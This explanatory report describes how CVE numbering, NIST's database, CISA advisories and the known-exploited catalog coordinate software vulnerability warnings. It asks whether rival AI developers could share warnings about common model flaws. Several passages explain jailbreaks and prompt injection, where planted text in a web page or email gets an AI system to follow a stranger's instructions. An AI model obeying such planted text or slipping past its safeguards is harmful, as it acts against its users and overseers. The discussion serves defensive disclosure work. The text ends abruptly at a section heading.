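# CVE records, government advisories and disclosure embargoes as a way to warn every AI developer of a shared flaw

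## What problem do vulnerability warnings solve, and why might AI developers need them?

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw, usually first to whoever can fix it and later to the public. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbering system gives each flaw a public ID. Government agencies send out alerts about flaws that attackers are using. When several companies have the same flaw, the people who know about it often agree to an embargo, keeping it secret while the companies prepare fixes.

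CVE records, government advisories and disclosure embargoes were developed for ordinary software. AI developers rely on them too, since an AI product is largely software, but AI models also fail because of their training rather than a programmer's mistake. A prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model may also work on a rival's, and the rival may never hear of it.

### The relay problem

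When one party learns of a flaw that many others share, the others cannot protect themselves until they know about it too. But a warning that reaches all of them will very likely also reach attackers.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed warnings about flaws between finders and companies since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which the center's staff wrote and have since revised, describes this work as a loop. After someone discovers a flaw, the people who know about it keep asking what they should do and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" until nothing remains to be done and nobody else needs to be told.

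Telling everyone at once about a flaw that has no remedy gives attackers the advantage until one appears. Telling no one leaves the flaw open for someone else to find, perhaps with worse intentions. Finders and vendors therefore negotiate over when to publish. Vendors call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders call it irresponsible to take so long over the patch. Because each side uses "responsible" to mean its own preference, the CERT Coordination Center prefers the term "coordinated disclosure" to the older "responsible disclosure".

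### One flaw, six browsers

In December 2025, Google and Apple both had to repair CVE-2025-14174, an error in Angle, a library of graphics code. SecurityWeek described it as an out-of-bounds memory access, meaning the program could touch memory outside the area it was supposed to use. Angle is part of both Chrome and WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari. Edge, Opera, Vivaldi and Brave share Chrome's underlying code and had the same problem. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything* (2025), an attacker could exploit the WebKit flaws Apple fixed that month by getting someone to visit a malicious web page, and plenty of software besides Safari uses WebKit to display pages.

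The memory error was the vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not anyone has written that policy down. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. Here, it is the code the attacker puts behind the malicious page. A patch is the update that removes the error. The vendor makes or maintains the product, and a downstream vendor builds somebody else's component into its own product, as Microsoft does with Chrome's code in Edge. The people and organisations who run the browsers are furthest downstream. They have to install the patch, and their copies stay vulnerable until they do.

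The press called the Angle error a zero-day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks by a large international group of experts, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability the provider does not know about, which leaves the provider "zero days" to prepare a patch before someone can exploit the flaw. Journalists often use the word more loosely, for any flaw that attackers were using before the patch came out. The staff of the CERT Coordination Center avoid the word because they find it so hard to define.

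Google and Apple appear to have coordinated their patches and announcements, and Microsoft and Vivaldi soon updated their browsers too. Google's first advisory did not identify the flaw. Outsiders could see that Chrome and Apple's products had the same flaw only after Google added the CVE number. The most basic use of a shared identifier is to show that different products have the same flaw, apart from any information the record gives about severity or repair.

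Besides the CERT Coordination Center, three American bodies do much of this work. MITRE, a non-profit corporation, launched the CVE system in 1999 and still runs it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency, funds the system and issues alerts. It describes CVE data as a public good that must stay free and open to everyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product details to CVE records.

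### Flaws around the model and flaws in the model

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. An AI system, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, is the model together with whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window, content filters, and connections to files or email.

Suppose a chatbot's website lets one customer read another customer's stored conversations because the code skips a permission check. An AI company made the product, but the flaw is an ordinary software vulnerability. A programmer can find the faulty lines, rewrite them and release the fix.

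A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a weapon, but explain it when the request comes in an unusual form. This is a model flaw, a weakness in how the model behaves. Engineers cannot trace it to a faulty line of code, because the behaviour comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the same weights also produce the good answers. The CERT Coordination Center expects AI systems to have all the traditional problems of software, plus others that come from training data, training methods, the models themselves and the way people use them.

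In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and prompts a model in a way that gets past its safeguards to obtain output it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants text in a web page, email or document that the AI system will read, and the system follows that text as though its user had written it. Prompt injection does not fit neatly into either sort of flaw. Treating a stranger's text as an instruction is a weakness of the model, but the amount of harm depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do, such as send messages or open private files.

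Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier is separate from the main model, so a company can change it without retraining that model.

Who holds the model also affects how easily a developer can fix a flaw. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so one change reaches every customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall or update the copies. Hosted models resemble online services, which can often repair a flaw for most of their customers quickly. Downloaded models are closer to internet-connected devices. The CERT Coordination Center notes that some of these devices need new firmware or physical replacement, if they get a repair at all.

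Either way, other companies build on the model. These downstream AI developers are in roughly the same position as Vivaldi was with Angle, because the flaw came from someone else's component. A developer that uses a hosted model may get the fix without doing anything or even noticing. One that has downloaded the weights, and perhaps trained them further, has to learn about the flaw and then act on it.

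### Why a developer might need to hear from a rival

Much of the case for relaying warnings in AI rests on flaws that appear in several companies' models at once, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls universal flaws. *FLARE-AI* found that a company that receives a report of one does not normally pass it on, so the finder has to contact every affected developer separately.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers had come to them several times to ask where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. Often the answer was "to several places", each with its own form, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Some people give up on the proper channels and post their jailbreaks on social media. Others tell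 only one developer, which has competitive reasons not to share the report, so other developers stay exposed. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" the reporting of software vulnerabilities.

The survey covered reporting forms and their policies, so it would probably miss an informal exchange between two companies' security teams. It was also presented alongside a new tool designed to send one report to many recipients, which is a possible source of bias. Even if developers do not share reports, that does not show how many flaws they have in common. Google and Apple had the same vulnerability because they used the same library. Rival AI developers mostly train their models separately, so a shared weakness needs some other explanation, and the value of a warning depends on how often other developers have the same flaw.

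### Four conditions

The software practice works as well as it does because, in the ordinary case, four things are true:

1. Someone can name the flaw, precisely enough for two companies to tell whether they have the same one.
2. Someone can list the affected parties.
3. Someone can make a fix.
4. The people who know can keep the secret until the fix is ready.

The Angle case met the first three conditions fairly comfortably, but it did not fully meet the fourth, since attackers were using the flaw before the patches came out. Coordination still helped, as several vendors repaired their products within a short time of one another. People designed the system for cases that meet every condition, but a warning can be worth sending when one is missing.

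The naming condition may be harder to meet than it looks. A given version of a program either contains a memory error or doesn't, but AI models are probabilistic, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Longpre and colleagues point out that models have no sharp boundary between an exploited and an unexploited state. Users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and once the developer changes something, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the problem. This makes it hard to settle whether a flaw reported in March is the same one somebody else reports in May.

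The CERT Coordination Center has already tried to warn of an AI flaw without being able to list the affected parties. Its note covered machine-learning classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can make small, deliberate changes to an input that cause any such classifier to mislabel it. The researchers who devised the method might have written another paper if told, but that would have repaired nothing already in use. The companies using such classifiers could have acted, but nobody had a list of them or a reliable way to tell from outside whether a product contained one. The staff concluded that the usual model, in which a product's vendor is the party best placed to fix it, may not suit some AI problems. A jailbreak that works on five well-known chatbots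 is easier to handle because the five companies are easy to find, though their downstream developers are not.

A fix can be something other than a patch. In 2004 the CERT Coordination Center responded to a vulnerability in the most popular browser of the day by advising people to use a different one. The advice was controversial, but it gave users something they could do. For a model flaw, the remedy might be further training, a change to the safeguard classifier, or a limit on what the surrounding software lets the model do. Developers can take these steps even though they may only block the prompts people have reported, without removing the weakness. If the model's weights are open, releasing a corrected version also doesn't fix the old copies.

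CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), co-written with the US National Security Agency and bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, warns that an embargo is more likely to leak as more participants join. It adds that a long embargo may not reduce the risk at all, because attackers can discover the flaw themselves. An embargo on a flaw shared by every major AI developer would need many participants. Leaked information might also be easier to use, because a jailbreak can consist only of wording that anyone who sees it can copy, whereas a browser exploit takes skill to write.

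Which of the four conditions hold for an AI flaw could depend on the kind of flaw. An ordinary bug in an AI company's website, a prompt injection against an email assistant and a jailbreak of an open-weight model could each meet a different set.

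## How does a flaw in one product become a public record that everyone can use?

A flaw enters the CVE system when someone reports it to an organisation authorised to give it a CVE number. MITRE shares this work with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). There were 502 by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many CNAs are software makers that number flaws in their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national response teams, research groups and firms that run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

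### Finding the right numbering authority

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, set the current procedure. Each CNA publishes a scope, such as all of one company's products, and may assign CVE IDs only to flaws within it.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a video player must first report it to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope fits best, which is usually the player's maker. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines to assign it a CVE number, or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability, it has up to 72 more hours to get another CNA to number it, so a vendor can't keep a public flaw out of the system by ignoring the report. MITRE acts as a "CNA of last resort" for flaws that no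 other CNA covers.

The vendor has more control while a flaw is still secret. If the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure. If the vendor accepts the flaw but doesn't want to number it, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to do so. Under the August revision, a CNA loses its first claim on a flaw if it takes requests only under terms that prevent people from taking the steps needed to get a number assigned and a record published.

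Sometimes the video player's maker finds that the error is in a library somebody else wrote. If the library's developers run a CNA, the player's maker must tell them and let them number the flaw first.

### What counts as one vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It adds the CERT Coordination Center's broader wording about violating a security policy. Neither part of the definition requires a programming error, so people can disagree about whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

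CNAs have to judge which flaws should get a number. They should assign one to an unsafe default setting, but not to a bug that has no effect on security or to an unsafe setting that an authorised user chose against the documentation. If the maker decides that its own product is vulnerable, other CNAs should normally accept that. If a CNA has made an honest effort and still cannot decide, it should assign a number anyway, so that people can refer to the problem while they argue about it.

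The main test for how many CVE numbers to assign is whether developers could fix one problem without fixing the other. If they could, each problem gets its own number. Products that contain the same faulty code share one number, which is why Google's and Apple's patches for Angle both carried CVE-2025-14174. Products that fail in a similar way but have no code in common should get separate numbers.

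When many companies implement the same protocol and some do it unsafely, each faulty implementation gets its own CVE number if the protocol can be followed safely. If it can't, the flaw is in the protocol itself and gets a single number. These rules are hard to apply to rival AI models that fail on the same prompt.

### Reserving the number and publishing the record

A CNA can reserve a CVE number before anyone announces the flaw. The people preparing fixes can then use the number among themselves, and every vendor can cite it in its advisory on the day of the announcement. Until then, the public entry has no details.

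Once a CNA has announced a number, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. A CNA may not assign a number to a flaw that everyone involved intends to keep secret permanently. If a numbered flaw is never disclosed, the CNA must reject the number.

The record must include:

- at least one product that is affected, or that may be;
- the type or cause of the flaw, usually taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of software mistake;
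- a description in English;
- a link to public information about the flaw somewhere other than the record itself.

CNAs should also list the vulnerable versions and any fixed ones. They should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, and they do not have to supply a severity score. If every product in the record runs only on its vendor's servers, as a hosted chatbot does, the CNA adds a tag to show this. CNAs update records later, adding fixes, merging duplicates, and marking a record as disputed when somebody challenges it.

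### Matching records to installed software

Someone who runs ten programs could read the records for all ten, but a hospital with thousands of machines needs a vulnerability scanner, which identifies the installed software and compares it with published records. This works only if the records and the scanner's inventory use the same name for the same product, and vendors are not consistent about names.

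The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has long filled this gap. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a new record usually appears in the NVD within an hour of its publication. An analyst then reads the linked material, searches for other public information, and assigns a CWE category. If nobody has yet scored the flaw, the analyst rates it under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do. The analyst also identifies the software and versions that may be vulnerable, using Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard naming scheme for products that scanners can read automatically. A second person checks the work before NIST publishes it. NIST calls the process "enrichment" and acknowledges that the product lists may have gaps.

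Scanners can still miss a component inside a larger program. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a supplier's list of the components in its product. With an SBOM for every product, a hospital could look up a faulty library and find each program that contains it, including programs whose makers have not yet announced the problem.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep a log of their own activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of software packages. In 2013 the maintainers accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up data from other servers while writing a log entry. An attacker who could get text of their choice into the log could use this feature to make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. This was often easy, since programs routinely log text that strangers send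 them. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and its number is CVE-2021-44228.

President Biden had ordered the creation of a board to examine major cyber incidents, and this was its first case. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructed the sequence:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately emails Apache about the flaw. |
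| 29 November | Apache developers start reviewing a fix, in discussions that anyone can read. |
| 1 December | The earliest known exploitation begins. It looks like someone testing the engineer's demonstration code. |
| 5–6 December | Apache adds the fix to Log4j's source code and prepares a trial release, without an advisory. |
| 9 December | The engineer warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat. Reports of attacks appear on Twitter. |
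| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0 early and makes the CVE number public. CISA issues a statement. |
| 13 December | CISA opens a public list of affected products. |
| 14 December | Apache fixes a second flaw, CVE-2021-45046, in version 2.16.0. |
| 17 December | CISA gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with Log4j. |
| 18 December | Apache fixes CVE-2021-45105 in version 2.17.0. |
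| 28 December | Apache fixes CVE-2021-44832 in version 2.17.1. |

Apache had decided that an embargo was impractical because so many people used Log4j. Its developers also worked in the open, so the fix was visible for more than a week before most users could install it. The Board thought it plausible that the Chinese security company behind the WeChat post had spotted the flaw by studying the trial release, but could not confirm this.

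The shared number let everyone refer to the same flaw. Under the current counting rules, a company that updates a faulty library inside its product does not get a new number, and its advisory should cite the library's number. A hospital that received notices from thirty suppliers could therefore see that all thirty concerned one flaw. CISA could build its product list around that flaw, and it added the number to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be using. NVD analysts gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. The later numbers helped administrators work out which upgrade fixed which problem, though the run of new releases wore people out. Someone who installed version 2.15.0 on the first day had three more upgrades to consider before the end of the year.

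The record for CVE-2021-44228 couldn't show people which of their own systems contained Log4j. There was no "customer list", as the Cyber Safety Review Board put it, because Apache, like most open-source projects, does not know who uses its software. Log4j was often inside a component of another component, where it was hard to find with ordinary scanning. Software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a product, were supposed to help with this. The Board spoke to groups whose members used them, and none reported finding Log4j that way. The lists varied in format and often left out version numbers.

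CISA filled part of the gap by manually compiling a list of vulnerable products on GitHub with outside researchers and vendors. People who used the list told the Board it was valuable. But the work began four days after the public disclosure, when attackers were already scanning the internet. A day later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. The CVSS score did not help organisations choose what to fix first, because it does not account for the importance of the machine that has the flaw. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

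The Board found less successful exploitation than experts had feared and learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because reporting is mostly voluntary and many organisations kept no record of Log4j attacks. The Board also had only 90 days and did not hear from every sector. It was more confident that Log4j was an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in systems for many years, perhaps a decade or longer.

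Log4Shell had a clear name and, fairly quickly, a fix. The hard part was listing the affected parties, the second of the four conditions. Like Apache, the developer of an open-weight model cannot contact everyone who has a copy.

### Who pays for the numbers

CISA is the CVE Program's only sponsor, and in April 2025 its contract with MITRE nearly expired without a replacement. CISA extended it at the last minute by 11 months, to March 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025) reported. If the funding had stopped, existing records would have stayed available on GitHub but no new ones would have been added, according to CPO Magazine (2025).

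Several alternatives followed the scare. Members of the CVE Board, which helps govern the program, announced a non-profit that could take it over, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025). In May 2025, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database, which EU law already required. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre started a scheme in which participating organisations issue numbers without relying on a central body.

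A second system protects against the failure of the first. But if the two systems number flaws separately, people have to work out whether two numbers refer to the same flaw, which is the problem CVE exists to prevent. The European database reduces this problem by listing CVE numbers next to its own.

CISA argued in 2025 that it should keep leading the CVE program because private bodies have conflicts of interest and might put shareholders ahead of national security. But CISA has its own interest in keeping that role, and the worst threat to the program so far came from a lapse in US government funding. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA branch responsible for the program, said its contracts and funding were secure but declined to give specifics.

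Some in Congress plan to write CISA's role in the CVE program into law through the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

### More records than analysts can handle

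The CVE Program published 48,171 records in 2025. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, forecast about 50,000 for the year. In April Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135. By 18 September the total had passed 67,000, and *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) cited a new forecast of 96,000, about twice the 2025 total.

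The NVD had fallen behind well before that. In an April notice, NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said of the rising numbers at a conference the same day that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

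Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of records:

1. flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which it aims to enrich within one business day;
2. flaws in software that the federal government uses;
3. flaws in "critical software", a category from a 2021 executive order that covers, for example, programs that run with special privileges or control access to data.

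Everything else still appears in the NVD, labeled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" group. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and anyone can email to ask it to enrich a particular record.

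A low-priority record still has a number, a description and any product details the CNA supplied, but it may lack the standard product names that scanners need. An organisation that relies on NVD data could then have the vulnerable program installed and get no alert. A flaw in a small AI company's product could easily be given low priority unless federal agencies use the product, the product counts as critical software, or attackers have already exploited the flaw.

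AI is one reason for the growth, though it is hard to say how much it contributes. On 30 July 2026 the program held an online forum on the subject, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In the notes (CVE Program, 2026), participants described tenfold increases in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Some reports cited files or functions that did not exist. Several people said the obviously bad reports were disappearing, but this did not necessarily help because polished reports take longer to disprove. Checking and sorting reports had become the main bottleneck. The organisers treated their survey as a trial run, and about half of the participants worked on receiving and checking reports, so the people under the most strain were probably overrepresented.

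Two speakers warned against reading too much into the totals. Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system, that more organisations now take part in it, and that only a small fraction of records need urgent action. Ben Edwards of the security firm Empirical Security saw signs that CNAs have recently been publishing more, but noted that people still have to review an AI's finding before it becomes a record. The number of flaws AI systems find can therefore rise much faster than the number of records.

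Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it, the same difficulty that slowed the response to Log4Shell. She suggested that suppliers add package URLs, standard addresses that show exactly where a component came from, to their software bills of materials (SBOMs).

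On 22 September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data. It covers four areas: governance, participation, technical systems and the content of the records. It proposes measures such as the share of records that meet set criteria and how often CNAs have to correct records after publication. Mascellino noted that it sets no targets or deadlines. The experts Starks (2026) consulted for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* were sceptical, partly because the plan did not address software identifiers and partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to tell whether quality was improving. Better descriptions would help human readers, but without consistent identifiers scanners would still miss some affected products.

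NIST has also asked for outside advice. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argued in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. The US government has started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities that AI finds. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said that the official promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

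### AI companies as numbering authorities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in other people's software during testing. A few days later Cerkovnik said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. The program has since drawn up a six-month trial, described in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, that would let companies that build the most advanced AI models assign CVE numbers to the flaws their systems discover.

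These are flaws that AI models find in other software. If a company's model discovers a memory error in a video library, the record names the library, and the library's developers have to fix it. The pilot does not give rival AI developers a new way to warn one another about jailbreaks of their own models.

Before the participating AI company assigns a number, it has to check whether another CNA should do so. It may not assign one if the software's maker is itself a CNA or if the program's list of partners places the maker under another CNA. If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company has to work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. Otherwise, it contacts the maker and explains that the maker may choose any CNA. If no CNA has numbered the flaw after 72 hours, the company can assign the number and publish the record itself.

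For a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings, 72 hours is very short. On its own, the rule would let an AI company publish details of a flaw three days after first contact, probably before a fix was ready. But the pilot also requires companies to follow a documented process for coordinated disclosure of medium- and high-severity flaws, tell makers before going public, and avoid exposing users to unpatched flaws where they can. The 72 hours therefore work better as a minimum wait before the AI company may step in than as a deadline for disclosure, but the CVE Program does not set a longer period for fixes.

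Other conditions respond to maintainers' complaints at the July forum. A person has to validate each finding, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce. It should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer doesn't want one. If the flaw could only matter in an unsupported or unrealistic installation, the company should not assign it a CVE number. After the six months, the program will review the results, including the extra work for everyone else, and decide whether to continue, change or end the arrangement.

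## How do government alerts turn a public record into action?

A CVE record does not require anyone to fix the flaw, and there are too many records for anyone to act on them all. CISA picks out the flaws that attackers are already using and tells people to fix those first, which federal civilian agencies must do.

### What CISA can order and what it can only recommend

CISA's lightest warning is an alert, a short notice of something new. In an alert on 2 June 2026, CISA (2026) announced evidence that attackers had used two flaws, one in the Linux kernel and one in Android. Joint advisories are longer and are written with other bodies, such as the FBI or foreign security agencies, often about the methods of a particular group of attackers. Nobody has to act on an alert or an advisory.

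Directives have legal force. US law allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue binding operational directives, which CISA develops and oversees. These set rules that can stay in force for years, while an emergency directive deals with one urgent threat, as CISA's December 2021 order on Log4j did.

Both kinds of directive apply to civilian executive branch agencies. They do not cover national security systems or certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies operate. Agencies cannot get a waiver from CISA.

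Federal directives bind some companies indirectly. The latest, BOD 26-04, applies to a contractor only if its contract requires it, but agencies must review their contracts to see whether they need changing, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, puts firmer pressure on cloud companies. Its matching rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, and after 7 March 2027 it will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow them (FedRAMP, 2026). An AI company with a FedRAMP-certified chatbot would have to follow these rules.

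Fixing the same flaws is optional for everyone else. When the KEV catalog began, CISA (2021) said it "strongly recommends" that private businesses and state and local governments fix them. Its acting director, Nick Anderson, made a similar appeal in June 2026.

### How a flaw gets into the catalog

CISA created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in November 2021 through a directive, BOD 22-01. The directive applied to every new entry, so CISA no longer needed a separate emergency directive for each dangerous flaw, as the law firm Clark Hill explained in *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive Aimed at Reducing the Significant Risk* (2021). CISA still issued one for Log4j six weeks later. By early December 2026 the catalog had 1,814 entries, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

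CISA's *BOD 22-01* page gives three criteria for adding a flaw:

1. It has a CVE number.
2. There is reliable evidence that attackers have used it against real targets.
3. There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

Most of the evidence comes from security companies, researchers and other governments. CISA meets with whoever reports an attack to review the findings. Its analysts also search public sources every day and pay for threat-intelligence services. They accept a vendor's statement that attackers are using a flaw in its product, but they check the original sources behind news stories and other companies' press releases. If they are not fully convinced, they keep a note of the flaw and wait for better evidence.

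CISA can list a flaw without the vendor's agreement. On 20 November 2026 it listed one in Cisco Expressway, a gateway for calls and video meetings, after the Russian security firm F6 described a break-in that used it. Three days later Cisco's advisory still did not acknowledge any malicious use, as ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days to Shut the Cisco Expressway Hole* (2026) pointed out.

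CISA will list an old flaw if it gets good evidence of past attacks, because some organisations never install the patch. A listing therefore does not mean that attacks are happening now. CISA removes an entry only when the vendor's update causes a worse problem than the flaw, and puts the entry back once the vendor has fixed the update.

### Why a severity score is a poor guide

Before the catalog, many organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to patch first. A CVSS base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CISA argued in BOD 22-01 that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. Many flaws with "critical" scores are complicated to exploit, and only researchers in laboratories have done so. Attackers may also combine several flaws with modest scores, using one to get into a system and the next to gain more control.

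CISA listed four flaws on 20 November. Three had a CVSS score of 9.8, and the fourth, in SAP's NetWeaver portal, had 6.5, which counts as medium severity. Federal agencies had until 23 November to fix all four, according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. An organisation that patched in order of severity might have left the SAP flaw for weeks.

### From two weeks to three days

BOD 22-01 normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in grave cases. An agency that could not apply the fix in time had to take the affected machine off its network. Agencies also had to report their progress, but the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

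On 10 June 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-04, which updates those rules and an older directive on internet-facing systems. CISA gives AI as one reason for the change, because attackers who use it may be able to turn a new patch into a working attack faster (*BOD 26-04*, 2026). Agencies must follow the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already citing the directive and setting three-day deadlines in November.

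The new deadlines come from a form of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CVSS gives a flaw a number, whereas SSVC takes the user through a few questions to a decision about how quickly to act. Two organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw if they use the affected software differently. BOD 26-04 has four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

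- **In KEV:** Is the flaw in the catalog?
- **Publicly exposed:** Can strangers reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Automatable:** Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control? A flaw that discloses all the information on the system also counts as total.

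The answers lead to one of five outcomes. Under the slowest, an agency can wait until the machine's next major upgrade to fix the flaw. Under the fastest, it must fix the flaw within three days and do a "forensic triage", which means checking whether an attacker has already broken in.

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Technical impact | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
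| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

A listing shortens the deadline in every row except the last, where it adds the triage. An agency can also change its deadline, for example by disconnecting a machine from the internet.

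Triage is needed because a patch blocks new attackers but does not remove one who is already inside. CISA's guidance recommends a schedule that starts when the flaw enters the catalog. Within two hours, an agency should determine whether the flaw calls for triage. Over the next day, it should save evidence, starting with data in memory that would be lost if the computer were switched off, and only then install the patch. It should submit a report within 72 hours.

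### One flaw, step by step

Rejetto HFS is a free program for sharing files over the web. When an administrator logs in, the server gives the browser a signed cookie as proof of identity. Versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.0 made the signing key with a random number generator that was not designed for security, and revealed some of the generator's other output to anyone who tried to log in. An attacker could use that output to work out the key, forge an administrator's cookie and run code on the server.

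Zach Hanley of the security company Horizon3.ai found the flaw with the help of Anthropic's Claude. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and is also a CNA, published the record for CVE-2026-61500 on 13 July 2026 as *Rejetto HFS < 3.2.1 Session Forgery via Predictable Signing Key* (2026). The record listed 3.2.1 as the fixed version and gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3. NIST had not added its own score by August, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-61500 Detail* (2026).

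On 15 July CISA added its SSVC answers to the record. It knew of no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and would gain total control. Under the new table, an agency would have had three days to fix an HFS server on the internet and 60 days to fix one used only on an internal network.

CISA put the flaw in the catalog on 30 November, with a deadline of 3 December. The listing cut the deadline for an internal server from 60 days to three and required the agency running it to check it for intruders. A server on the internet already had a three-day deadline, but now needed the check too. The same day, CISA listed a flaw in the website software TYPO3 that leaks the locations of uploaded files. Its deadline was 14 days, which fits a flaw with only partial impact.

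The listing came nearly two months after VulnCheck reported attacks on HFS, according to *CISA adds Rejetto HFS and TYPO3 flaws to KEV* (Delgado, 2026). The attacks began as small-scale probing. In late November, the security firm GreyNoise described a group that had broken into an HFS server and used it as a relay in a campaign that targeted Check Point's security management servers with AI tools.

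CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of getting evidence of exploitation, so it may have found the October reports unconvincing. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the delay because it sells its own list of exploited flaws, which it advertises as often ahead of CISA's.

### Does a listing speed up repairs?

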